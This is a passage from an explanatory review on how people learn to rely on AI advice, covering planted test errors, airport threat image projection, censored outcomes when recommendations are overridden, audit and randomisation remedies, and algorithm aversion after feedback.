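Participants also learned nothing from the probes, because they got no feedback and didn't know which puzzles were probes. In a second experiment with 526 people, the software used answers to the probes to decide what help to show. When the AI was uncertain, the software withheld advice from overreliant people. Their accuracy was 3 points above the AI's, compared with 3 points below it with the usual display. There was no significant gain across all participants. The simulated AI was also uncertain exactly when it was wrong, so the software had a far more reliable sign of errors than a real system is likely to have.

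### Fictional threats in airport screening

Airports have planted test cases in screeners' ordinary work for years. Threat image projection software inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. Hofer and Schwaninger report in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a message tells screeners when they have found a projected threat, missed one, or raised an alarm on a bag with no projection. In the last case, staff search the bag.

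In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the projected threats also did better in the covert tests, with almost 50% higher odds of passing for each one-standard-deviation increase in their score.

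Scores become dependable only after many cases. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in skill. In the first half-year, scores needed 93 projections per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression, and 357 to reach 0.9. Their formula for changing the length of a test implies that two projections would give a reliability of about 0.05. Two probes could sort the puzzle solvers because the solvers differed greatly in how they used the AI. Trained screeners are all fairly good, so an employer who judged such professionals by two planted errors would mostly be measuring luck.

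The airport data show that planted cases can measure performance, but not that they improve it. The screeners' hit rate rose over the four years, but all of them saw projections, and they may only have become familiar with the pictures. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at airports with the system than at airports without it, but the two groups could also differ in other ways, such as training. Screeners also don't receive recommendations from an AI, so the evidence is more about alertness to rare threats than reliance on advice.

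### The costs of planted errors

Planted errors make the AI look worse than it is. Suppose it makes 10 errors in 1,000 real cases and an employer adds 30 cases with wrong recommendations, about the rate at which airports insert fake threats into X-ray images. The apparent error rate rises from 1% to 3.9%, and a person needs only 76 cases, instead of 299, for a 95% chance of seeing an error. Someone who is right 90% of the time alone should still follow the AI at either error rate, so the exaggeration does no harm if they judge by overall accuracy. But to someone who is right 97% of the time, the AI would look less accurate than they are when it is actually more accurate, which would favour overruling it.

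Employers could prevent this by reporting the AI's real error rate separately from the planted errors. But if planted cases help mainly by making errors seem common, as in the letter searches, reporting the real rate might remove some of the benefit. It wouldn't necessarily remove all of the benefit, because students who got feedback still improved even though they could tell afterwards which trials had been planted.

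Artificial errors may also differ from real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine 600 images from an airport's system. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the other items, which made it easier to spot. Without this flaw, the miss rate would have risen only from about 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out the simplest bags lowered detection much more, by about 10 percentage points. Making artificial errors look realistic is therefore not enough if they appear in unrealistically easy cases.

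Using real errors the AI has made would avoid much of this problem. One person sees few of them, but 20 people who each handle 20 cases a day would together see about four a day if the AI is wrong 1% of the time. If someone finds out how the cases turned out, everyone can learn from all the errors. Using closed cases also avoids giving doctors deliberately bad advice about patients who are waiting for treatment, though doctors may notice that a patient isn't theirs.

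Easy errors best reveal who accepts advice without checking it, but they also seem to damage people's opinion of an AI most. An employer who only wants to measure overreliance can plant easy errors and not disclose the results, as Swaroop and colleagues did. One who wants to teach people has to reveal the errors, and would do better to plant them in the types of case where the AI actually fails.

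The planted cases should also include correct recommendations. The airport system Buser and colleagues studied recorded only hits and misses, so a screener who raised an alarm at every bag would have had a perfect score. Similarly, people who see only wrong planted recommendations can pass by rejecting everything. Feedback on both kinds would also show people when they had rejected good advice.

Finally, a message that a case wasn't planted can be falsely reassuring. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see projected threats may assume a bag is safe when the system reports that it projected nothing. Similarly, someone who questions an AI's answer and learns that the case wasn't planted could assume the answer is correct, even though they may have found a real error.

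## When overriding the AI hides the outcome

Suppose an AI recommends a biopsy for a suspicious growth. The doctor thinks the growth is harmless, overrules the AI and sends the patient home. Nobody takes a tissue sample, so the doctor doesn't learn whether the AI was right. If the doctor had followed the recommendation, a laboratory test would have shown whether the growth was harmless.

The patient's true condition is now a censored outcome, meaning that the decision prevents anyone from observing it. Unlike a late result, the condition won't become known with time unless a missed cancer eventually makes the patient ill.

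Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have cancer. Working alone, the doctor correctly judges 80% of the patients with cancer and 80% of those without it. The AI correctly judges 90% of each group, and its mistakes are independent of the doctor's. The doctor reads the AI's recommendations but always follows their own judgment.

| Doctor's decision | AI's recommendation | Patients | Patients with cancer | Does the doctor find out? |
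|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Biopsy | 160 | 144 | Yes |
| Biopsy | No biopsy | 160 | 16 | Yes |
| No biopsy | Biopsy | 100 | 36 | No |
| No biopsy | No biopsy | 580 | 4 | No |

Overriding the AI hides the outcome only when the doctor rejects a recommended biopsy. When the doctor orders a biopsy against the AI's advice, the laboratory results show that the AI was right for 144 of 160 patients. But of the 100 patients whose recommended biopsies the doctor rejects, 36 go home with cancer, and the doctor learns about none of them. A reliance summary based on these records would leave out those 100 decisions.

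The records also give little information about the AI's accuracy. It was right for 288 of the 320 patients who had biopsies. Its accuracy over all 1,000 patients could be anywhere from 29%, if it was wrong for the other 680, to 97%, if it was right for all of them.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the recorded outcome of a case. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives refused loans and bail as examples. A court sees whether a defendant returns without committing another offence only after granting bail.

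The problem can also distort the accuracy figures that people get from an AI's developer or their employer. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy calculated from observed outcomes alone may be too high where it matters most, for instance if the people who didn't get bail would not have reoffended. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) describe an extreme case in which every loan applicant would repay, but the lender accepts only the 10% who have a certain characteristic. All the borrowers repay, so the lender's rule looks perfect, and the lender never discovers that it was wrong to reject the other 90%.

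### Outcomes that the action changes

Many actions change the outcome they reveal, unlike a biopsy, which shows whether a growth is cancerous without affecting the answer. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, studied a child abuse hotline, where call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. They point out that the social worker's visit may itself make the child safer.

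Suppose an AI recommends visits for 100 children, 50 of whom would come to harm without a visit, and visits prevent half of that harm. A call worker who follows every recommendation will see 25 children come to harm and may conclude that the AI was wrong about the other 75, and the AI would seem even less accurate if the visits prevented more harm.

The two problems need different remedies. If the outcome is censored, someone has to find the missing result. More results of the same kind won't help if the outcome was changed, because the known result is about a different question from the one the AI was answering.

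### A supervisor who learns only by acting

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, worked out mathematically what censored outcomes do to someone who supervises a machine over many cases. The supervisor in their model, such as a doctor deciding on biopsies, goes through the same steps each time:

1. The supervisor forms a private opinion about whether the case needs action.
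2. The machine gives its recommendation.
3. The supervisor combines the two, giving the machine more weight the more they believe in it, and acts if the chance that action is needed is high enough.
4. After acting, the supervisor sees whether the machine was right and updates their belief about it by Bayes' rule. After not acting, they see nothing and leave the belief alone.

The last step is verification bias. The supervisor knows that the machine is one of two types, one better than they are and one worse, but doesn't know which. Their belief b is the probability that the machine is the better type. This belief is easier to follow as log-odds, log(b ÷ (1 − b)), which is 0 when b is 50% and changes by a fixed amount with each kind of observation.

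Take first a supervisor who always follows the machine. The average change in log-odds per case, or drift, is:

Drift = p × α × log(αB ÷ αW) + (1 − p) × (1 − β) × log[(1 − βB) ÷ (1 − βW)]

- p is the share of cases that need action.
- α is the sensitivity of the machine in use, the share of cases needing action in which it recommends action.
- β is its specificity, the share of the other cases in which it recommends no action.
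- αB and βB are the sensitivity and specificity of the better type, and αW and βW are those of the worse type.

The first term comes from correct recommendations to act and the second from false alarms. No term covers cases where the machine recommends no action, because the supervisor then doesn't act or see the outcome.

Suppose the better type of machine has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and the worse type 0.7. A correct alarm adds log(0.9 ÷ 0.7), or 0.25, to the log-odds that the machine is the better type. A false alarm subtracts 1.10, because the worse type produces three times as many. Among 1,000 patients of whom 20% have cancer, the better machine gives 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones. It also correctly recommends no biopsy for 720 patients, but this adds nothing to the log-odds. The log-odds therefore change by 180 × 0.25 − 80 × 1.10, or about −43, which is −0.043 per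 patient. At that rate, a belief of 50% falls to about 1% after 100 patients, although the machine is the better type.

| Share of cases that need action | Drift if the machine is better | Drift if the machine is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.076 | −0.279 |
| 20% | −0.043 | −0.228 |
| 50% | +0.058 | −0.077 |
| 70% | +0.125 | +0.024 |

The supervisor's belief in the better machine drifts down whenever fewer than about 33% of cases need action. Belief in the worse machine drifts up when more than about 65% of cases need action, because the machine then has few chances to raise false alarms and the supervisor never sees the cases it misses.

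### Endless wavering, or settling on the wrong machine

A real supervisor who lost faith in the machine would start to overrule it, which changes what they see. Suppose the earlier doctor, who is right 80% of the time, considers a 20% chance of cancer enough to justify a biopsy. The doctor can then reasonably follow the machine if their belief in it is above 50%, and their own judgment if it is below.

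While the doctor follows the machine, belief in the better machine falls by an average of 0.043 per patient. Once belief drops below 50%, the doctor orders biopsies on their own judgment. The doctor then sees how the machine did both on patients it recommended for biopsy and on those it didn't. This is a fairer test, and belief rises by an average of 0.037 per patient until the doctor goes back to following the machine.

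The cycle never ends. By these figures, the doctor follows the machine for about 47% of patients in the long run and is right about 85% of the time, compared with 90% for someone who always followed it. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the cycle continues forever whenever the machine is better and the share of cases needing action is at or below the break-even point, here 33%. If the share is above that point, the supervisor eventually becomes certain that the machine is better.

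If the machine is worse, the supervisor finds out for certain as long as the share of cases needing action is no higher than the second break-even point, here 65%. Above that point, the supervisor's belief that the machine is the better one tends to rise when it is already high and fall when it is already low, so early luck can permanently determine whether the supervisor finds out. For example, an engineer might investigate reported faults, 70% of which are real, with the same accuracy as the doctor and the same 50% switching point. If the engineer starts out 90% sure that the worse machine is the better one, they have at least a 50% chance of following it forever.

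Neither the doctor nor the engineer dislikes machines. *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), a summary from ESMT Berlin, the researchers' business school, concludes that persistent overriding isn't necessarily a sign of algorithm aversion. An employer who reassured the wavering doctor about AI would be addressing the wrong problem.

### Which assumptions drive the result

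The most important assumption is that the supervisor learns nothing from cases without a verified outcome, when in fact they could learn a good deal. In the example, the doctor and the better machine would both judge a biopsy unnecessary in 58% of cases, compared with only 46% for the doctor and the worse machine. Each such agreement should therefore raise the odds that the machine is the better type by a factor of 1.26, almost as much as a correct alarm does (1.29).

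De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a supervisor who uses this evidence fully will always identify the machine correctly eventually. Partial use can be enough. In the example, the doctor would stop wavering if they gave unverified cases about a third of their proper weight. The verified cases alone would also be enough if the doctor interpreted them differently. When the doctor follows every recommendation, 69% of biopsies find cancer with the better machine and 37% with the worse one, so someone who knew to expect those rates could soon tell which machine they had.

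In this model, a supervisor can still learn when outcomes are hidden, but fails to if they also ignore what the remaining evidence implies. The model's other assumptions make learning easier than it would be in practice. Its supervisor knows how common cancer is and exactly how accurate each type of machine would be, and can treat the machine's errors as independent of their own. Real users know none of this, and they may share some of the AI's errors, as the recruiter did with the biased hiring tool.

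A second assumption is that the supervisor always makes the best choice for the case at hand and never acts just to learn. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* justifies this by the high stakes, and it seems right for most doctors. But the assumption also rules out the most direct solution, which is to sometimes follow the AI's advice just to see the outcome.

The theorems also describe what happens over an unlimited number of cases with a machine that never changes. A doctor may see only a few hundred relevant patients before the next software update, which may be too few to reach the long-run result, so the direction of the drift matters more to that doctor than where it would end.

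De Véricourt and Gurkan then consider a biased supervisor. If the doctor in the example gave the machine's errors more than about twice their proper weight, their belief in the machine would fall even while they relied on their own judgment, and they would end up rejecting the better machine for good. But some extra weight on errors can protect people from a bad machine. The engineer would need to overweight errors by only about 25% to be sure of eventually rejecting the worse machine.

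Finally, the model does not require one type of machine to be better than the supervisor and the other worse. In another version, the supervisor should act with the first type only if both they and the machine see a need, and with the second type if either does. When few enough cases need action, a supervisor who has the second type will wrongly conclude that they have the first. They will keep requiring agreement and will miss cases that only one of them spotted.

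### How people learn from selective feedback

Psychologists were worried about hidden outcomes long before AI advice. Einhorn and Hogarth's *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981) describes their 1978 formal model of why people stay confident in poor judgment. An employer, for example, can't see how rejected applicants would have performed. The outcomes the employer does see depend on how many applicants would have succeeded anyway, how many the employer hires, and how the job itself affects those who get it.

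Suppose 60% of applicants would do well in a job, and training raises that to 80%. An employer who hires at random will see four out of five recruits succeed and may take this as proof of good judgment. Einhorn and Hogarth found, through mathematical analysis rather than an experiment on people, that such overconfidence could be learned and kept under a wide range of conditions.

Experiments have been more reassuring. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, in *Constructivist Coding* (2007), gave people selective and biased feedback and found that it did not make their later decisions worse. People reconstructed their experience using their general knowledge of the task, rather than simply storing the outcomes they had seen. Three further experiments, in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?*, supported the explanation that when people don't see an outcome, they remember the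 case as though the result they thought most likely had occurred.

That habit does little harm when people's guesses are mostly right. It could be a problem when someone overrides an AI, because the guess is then the judgment in dispute. If the doctor from the first table remembers every patient who had no biopsy as healthy, the doctor will remember all 100 rejected recommendations as false alarms.

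| | True figure | As the doctor would remember it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 90% | 87% |
| Doctor right | 80% | 84% |
| AI's biopsy recommendations that were correct | 69% | 55% |

The AI's lead shrinks from 10 points to 3. Here each override adds to the evidence against the AI, whereas in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model a hidden case leaves the supervisor's belief unchanged.

Researchers do not yet know which of these accounts describes people who take advice from an AI. Experiments on AI advice have generally shown participants either every outcome or none. To find out, researchers would need to compare participants who see the outcome only when they act with participants who see it every time.

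### Auditing a random sample of overrides

The most direct remedy is to act on some of the rejected recommendations, chosen at random so that they are typical of all of them. In the example, biopsies for 50 of the 100 patients would find about 18 cancers, a rate of 36% (95% confidence interval about 23% to 51%). The doctor thinks a biopsy is worthwhile when the chance of cancer is at least 20%, so these overrides were mostly a mistake. With the worse machine, the rate would be about 13%, and the doctor would be right to keep overriding it.

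The comparison with 20% is essential because the AI was wrong about 64 of the 100 patients, so an auditor who only counted right and wrong recommendations would conclude that the doctor's overrides were usually justified. The supervisor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model would make a similar mistake if they learned the outcome of every rejected recommendation and kept updating in the same way. Their belief in the better machine would drift down instead of up, because the audit would add many false alarms and still leave out the cases in which neither the supervisor nor the machine recommended a biopsy.

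Checking those cases too would show the AI's overall accuracy, but it is expensive. Only 4 of the 580 patients have cancer, so a clinic would need about 430 random biopsies for a 95% chance of finding at least one cancer.

*Belief in the Unstructured Interview* describes a 1979 law that accidentally created something like an audit. It forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 more applicants, whom the school had first rejected largely because of interviews. By the end of their training and a further year of practice, these students did not differ meaningfully from those first accepted in drop-out rates, academic and clinical performance, or honours. Without the law, the interviewers would never have known this. But the 50 may have been the most promising of the rejected applicants, so a planned audit should choose cases at random.

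Auditing costs money and exposes people to risk. It can mean performing a biopsy that the doctor considers unnecessary or releasing a defendant whom the judge thinks dangerous. Wei's mathematical analysis helps show when the information is worth the expected loss. Suppose a lender gains 20 from each repaid loan and loses 80 from each default, so it needs a repayment rate of 80% to break even. If it expects a rate of 75% for one type of applicant, it expects to lose 5 on the next loan to that type.

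If that 75% rests on the equivalent of only two past cases, one repayment would raise the estimate to 83%, and each further loan would then earn 3.3 on average. The experiment pays for itself if the lender expects to make at least two more such loans. If the 75% rests on 100 cases, one repayment hardly changes it, and the lender should stop. Wei proves that whenever future gains count for less than present ones, the best policy is lenient at first and becomes stricter as evidence accumulates. When the distant future counts as much as the present, the best policy never stops accepting some applicants, however bad the record looks.

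An organisation can reduce the losses from audits by auditing only close decisions, in which the person nearly followed the AI. In these cases, the person judged acting to be almost as good as not acting. But the results then apply only to close decisions, not to those in which people override the AI with confidence.

### Following up people and comparing similar cases

Sometimes an organisation can learn the outcome without acting on the AI's recommendation. A clinic can examine patients again after a year or look them up in a cancer registry. A lender may be able to see whether a rejected applicant repaid a similar loan from someone else. Follow-up shows what happened when nobody acted on the recommendation, which the person who overrode it needs to know.

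Following up overridden cases reveals only the outcomes that the follow-up detects. Liu and colleagues note that researchers observe some health outcomes only for patients who stay within a health system. If 100 rejected recommendations include 36 missed cancers and follow-up detects 25 of them, the clinic will put the cancer rate at 25% instead of 36%. If a slow-growing cancer has caused no symptoms after a year, the override will look correct. A loan that an applicant got elsewhere may have been smaller or on easier terms, so its outcome may not show whether the applicant would have repaid the original loan.

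A cheaper method is to use the results of similar cases in which someone did act, such as biopsies another doctor ordered for growths that looked much the same. Liu and colleagues show how this can give a precise answer under two assumptions. The records must contain everything relevant that influenced the decision to act, and every type of case must have a real chance of action. The analyst then weights each observed case by 1 ÷ (the chance of action in cases like it). If one in four similar patients received a biopsy, each patient who had one counts as four.

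The first assumption is hard to defend for overrides. A good doctor rejects a recommendation because of something the software couldn't take into account, such as how the growth felt to the touch. Patients who look identical in the records may then differ in the very thing that led one doctor to override the software and another to follow it, and the method would make the overrides look worse than they were.

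### Treating expert agreement as the answer

The second assumption fails when experts always decide the same way about some type of case. If call workers never send a social worker in response to a certain kind of report, there are no observed outcomes to use for reports of that kind. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' shared decision as the label in such cases and the observed outcome in the rest.

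Agreement among call workers is hard to measure because usually only one of them handles each report. One method trains a model to predict what a call worker would decide, then checks whether each confident prediction depends on the past decisions of many workers or just a few. If many workers' decisions support the prediction, the method infers that the workers would agree. Applied to the hotline, it improved precision for cases that call workers saw as high-risk but that the deployed software's target, placing the child outside the home, did not fully capture.

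Expert agreement shows what experts would decide, but whether that decision is correct is a matter of judgment. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the data alone can't rule this out. They suggest comparing how the inferred decisions treat different demographic groups, which may reveal a problem but can't prove there is none.

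The danger is greater when the label is used to judge overrides. Suppose a second doctor, as accurate as the first, reviews the 100 rejected recommendations. If the two doctors make errors independently, the second will recommend a biopsy for about 42 of the patients. If they make exactly the same errors, the second will recommend no biopsies and confirm every override, including the 36 that missed a cancer.

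### Randomising who sees the recommendation

The remedies so far look for missing outcomes. A fourth approach doesn't need them to test whether the AI's advice makes decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used it in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there decide whether to release an arrested person on a signature, with no money down, or to require cash bail. A scoring system recommends one or the other, and judges in the trial saw its recommendation in only a random selection of cases.

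A judge can err by releasing on a signature someone who then offends, or by requiring bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The second error can't be observed, because once bail is required, nobody sees what the person would have done without it. This table uses invented figures for 1,000 cases in each group to show how randomisation gets around the problem.

| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
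|---|---|---|
| Signature release, no offence | 560 | 565 |
| Signature release, offence | 140 | 125 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 310 |

Let N be the number of people in each group who would stay out of trouble after a signature release. N is unknown, but people were assigned to the groups at random, so it should be about the same in both. In the first group, the judge wrongly required bail from N − 560 people and made N − 560 + 140 = N − 420 errors in total. In the second group, the total was N − 565 + 125 = N − 440. The recommendations therefore prevented 20 errors, whatever N is.

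This identifies the difference in errors but not the total. With these figures, the judge's errors in the first group could number from 145 to 440. The method also requires that the recommendation affect people only through the judge's decision. If defendants or police officers also saw it and behaved differently as a result, N would no longer be the same in both groups.

In the actual trial, judges who saw the recommendations agreed with them in about 75% of cases, compared with 70% when the recommendations weren't shown, but the error rate didn't change. The trial had about 950 cases in each group. With figures like those in the table, the estimated difference would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the true effect could be a modest benefit or a modest harm. Detecting a true difference of 2 points would take about 20,000 cases in each group.

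Ben-Michael and colleagues could also set limits on how the scoring system would have done alone. In 21% of cases, judges who had not seen its advice chose a signature release where it recommended cash bail, and the outcomes are visible. In another 9%, they required cash bail where it recommended a signature release, and the outcomes are hidden. If, for example, 80% of the people in the visible disagreements stayed out of trouble, the system would have made about 12 more errors than the judges in those disagreements per 100 cases. Even if it was right in every hidden disagreement, it would still have made about 3 more errors than the judges overall.

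In predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, the system alone made significantly more errors than the judges, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who didn't need it. Judges who overrode it were therefore often right, and an employer who urged them to follow it more would have made their decisions worse.

The trial can show in which types of case the recommendations help, and Ben-Michael and colleagues derive rules for when to show a recommendation and when to follow it. A judge can't learn from the trial whether a particular override was correct, so it can't replace feedback on individual cases. The drawback is that some decisions are made without advice that might have improved them, although nobody knows before the trial whether it would.

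## When feedback on errors makes people reject good advice

The doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's paper saw only some of the outcomes and stopped trusting a good machine. People who see every outcome can make the same mistake, because even a good AI sometimes errs, and each error gives them a reason to overrule it next time.

Feedback causes an overcorrection when the underreliance it adds does more harm than the overreliance it removes. Suppose a person disagrees with an AI in 100 yes-or-no cases before receiving feedback on the AI's errors and in another 100 afterward, and the AI is right in 70 cases each time.

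| | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong recommendation | 24 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Rejected a right recommendation | 14 of 70 | 35 of 70 |
| Right answers | 62 | 53 |

The person now follows half as many wrong recommendations and is slightly better at telling right ones from wrong ones (d′ rises from 0 to 0.25). Accuracy still falls by nine points, because the person avoids 12 errors but makes 21 new ones by rejecting correct recommendations. A researcher who measured only overreliance would miss this drop and conclude that the feedback had worked.

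If the AI is right in a share p of disagreements, accuracy falls whenever:

p × (fall in the share of right recommendations followed) > (1 − p) × (fall in the share of wrong ones followed)

In the example, rejecting more right recommendations loses 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21, while rejecting more wrong ones gains only 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12. Overcorrecting is easier when the AI is more accurate. If it were right in 90% of disagreements, the share of wrong recommendations followed would have to fall nine times as far as the share of right ones to break even.

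This treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If following a wrong recommendation did more than 1.75 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the person in the table would be better off after the feedback, despite getting fewer answers right.

### Trying to beat a rule that is right 70% of the time

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, asked people to judge from three grades on a report card whether a student had made the honours roll. They gave participants a simple rule, to answer "honours" if at least two of the grades were As, and told them it was right 70% of the time. One group also read that most people can't beat 70% and that those who try do a lot worse.

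Most participants departed from the rule anyway and scored lower than they would have by always following it. Those who received feedback departed from it more than those who received none.

If nothing on the report card reveals when the rule is wrong, someone who follows it in a share f of cases can expect this accuracy:

0.7 × f + 0.3 × (1 − f) = 0.3 + 0.4 × f

When a rule is right 70% of the time, every ten departures from it per 100 cases mean four fewer right answers. Someone who follows the rule after each success and departs from it after each error will follow it 70% of the time and get 58% of cases right. Without feedback, they would not know about the errors that lead them to depart from the rule.

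Feedback can also make a bad hunch look good. Suppose a participant suspects that the rule fails for students with a low mathematics grade, when it is right for 70% of them too. In ten such cases, the rule has a 15% chance of being wrong at least five times. A participant who tests five separate hunches this way has a better than even chance of finding at least one that seems to work.

Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, describe a similar explanation from the earlier paper. Feedback encourages people to abandon their strategy after a wrong answer, and they can't tell that it was the best one available. Looking for patterns can help, since Li and Steyvers' participants learned from feedback when the AI's stated confidence predicted its errors. But it doesn't help when the remaining errors are unpredictable.

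Sieck and Arkes' first experiment gives weaker evidence that feedback makes people less likely to use good advice. They had 114 students predict whether survey respondents, presented as possible jurors, would allow a terminally ill patient to end their own life. Some students could click a button to see the prediction of a statistical equation that was right about 74% of the time. Those who had received feedback on 120 earlier cases clicked it in 30% of the test cases, compared with 43% for those who hadn't, but the difference was not significant. Both groups got 65% right, well below the equation's accuracy.

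### Choosing a forecaster after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence. In its first study, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates, as a percentile. A statistical model predicted the same students' percentiles from the same information. Depending on their group, participants first saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, 15 of their own, both or neither. They then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

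The model was better, but people who had seen its results were much less likely to choose it. Seeing their own results did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own judgment. The same pattern appeared in two online studies with 410 and 1,036 people, who ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and in a study where 354 people chose between the model and another participant.

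In the group that saw both sets of results, many participants turned down a model they had just seen outperform them. Across all five studies, 610 of 741 people in such groups saw the model make smaller errors than the human forecaster. But in the first study, judging by the sample sizes, only 61 of 90 did. For the other 29, choosing their own forecasts was reasonable given the results they saw.

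Leaving such people out weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. In the first study, the published test results imply a correlation of about 0.29 between having seen the model outperform the human and choosing the human. In the two airline studies, where the model's errors were about half as large as people's, the correlations were 0.09 (not significant) and 0.11. Seeing an algorithm's errors may therefore put people off less when it is clearly more accurate than they are, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

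### Whether the aversion appears and lasts

Dietvorst and colleagues' participants made one choice and could not revise it. People who use an AI at work decide in each case whether to rely on it, so they have many chances to return to it.

Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, studied 87 people making successive forecasts with an algorithm whose advice was generally good but sometimes bad. They found no clear aversion immediately after bad advice, and their estimates suggested that people relied on the algorithm more over time. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest, brief aversion. In Ahn and colleagues' larger experiments, people gave the AI less weight just after it had misled them, but feedback raised the average weight they gave it over the session.

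Use of an algorithm can also fall over a longer period. *Are engineers more likely to avoid algorithms after they see them err?* tracked 427 people who received inaccurate advice from an algorithm while predicting exchange rates or temperatures over nine days. Engineers used the algorithm less and less. Feedback should lead people to use a bad algorithm less, so this decline need not be a sign of aversion.

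Other findings conflict partly because researchers define "algorithm aversion" differently. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* notes that some apply the term to any disapproval of an algorithm that may be superior, whether or not people have seen it fail. By that definition, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite of aversion in *Algorithm appreciation*, where laypeople in six experiments followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with Dietvorst and colleagues' results, because their participants also had more confidence in the model than in themselves until they saw its errors.

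### Higher standards for machines, or ordinary learning

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. An alternative explanation is that people expected more of the algorithm, so its mistake surprised them more. Under the Bayesian rule described earlier, someone who updates correctly also reacts more strongly to an error from an adviser they expected to be right.

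Participants' estimates from the first study help distinguish between these explanations. The table shows how many forecasts they thought would fall within five percentiles of the truth. The last row gives the actual rates, calculated from what each method would have earned.

| What participants had seen | Their estimate for the model | Their estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
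| Only their own results | 48% | 27% |
| Only the model's results | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual rate | 18% | 14% |

No group's average estimate of the model was too low. People began by rating it far too highly, and seeing its results brought their estimates closer to the truth. Even the estimated lead became more accurate, falling from 10 points among those who had seen nothing to 5 among those who had seen both, when the real lead was 4.

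People did learn more from the model's results than from their own. Seeing the model's results closed about 64% of the gap between the average estimate and the truth, while seeing their own closed about 42%. But the larger airline study shows little sign of a double standard. Its participants estimated how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank perfectly, and seeing results closed 62% of the gap for the model and 57% for themselves. The study's confidence ratings fit Dietvorst and colleagues' account better, since only confidence in the model fell significantly.

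A desire for perfect predictions explains little of why people reject a model after seeing it err. In every group where the researchers asked about both forecasters, people thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction. In the larger airline study, among participants who thought the model would be perfect more often than they would, 63% of those who hadn't seen its results chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

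Ordinary learning explains why people lost confidence in the model better than it explains why they bet on the human. On average, people who had seen both the model's and the human's results still thought the model was slightly better, yet most of them bet on the human. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the two also chose the human, especially after seeing the model's results. Seeing the model's errors seems to shrink its perceived lead until it is too small to overcome a preference for human judgment.

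### Overconfidence and judging by results

Overconfidence may explain part of that preference. After the test in Sieck and Arkes' first experiment, students estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. Those who had received feedback said 49% and those who hadn't said 61%, but the true figure was about 25% for both groups. Feedback made students more modest afterwards, but it didn't reduce their confidence during the task or lead them to use the equation more.

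Sieck and Arkes describe a second experiment from the 1986 paper, in which people picked baseball's most valuable player for each of 19 seasons. The participants knew that the rule of always choosing the player from the highest-placed team would be right about 75% of the time. Those who knew more about baseball were more confident, used the rule less and got fewer seasons right.

People's overconfidence in their own forecasts can't be the whole explanation, because they also turned against Dietvorst and colleagues' model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

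People may also judge a decision by how it turned out. Sieck and Arkes give the example of an aid that is right 87% of the time and a doctor who is right 74% of the time. If their errors are independent and each case has two possible answers, the aid is right and the doctor wrong in about 23% of cases, and the reverse is true in about 10%. A doctor who always follows the aid will give up about three right answers for every seven errors the aid prevents. If the doctor counts each lost right answer as a bad decision, the aid will seem much less useful than it is.

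This may explain why trust falls most after people have acted on a wrong recommendation, as in Li and colleagues' data. It doesn't explain Dietvorst and colleagues' results well, because their participants turned against the model after watching practice forecasts that had no consequences for them.

At work, people may also reject good advice for reasons unrelated to errors they have seen. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which a worker overrides a more accurate algorithm to appear skilled, since skilled workers have good reason to disagree with it more often. Feedback about the algorithm's accuracy would not remove that motive. Almog's remote workers, who took less advice when an evaluator was watching, may have had a similar motive.

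### A few confident errors

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested how a short run of bad advice from an otherwise dependable AI affects users' trust. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment and then learned the result. The questions had made-up premises, so participants could not know the answers or look them up.

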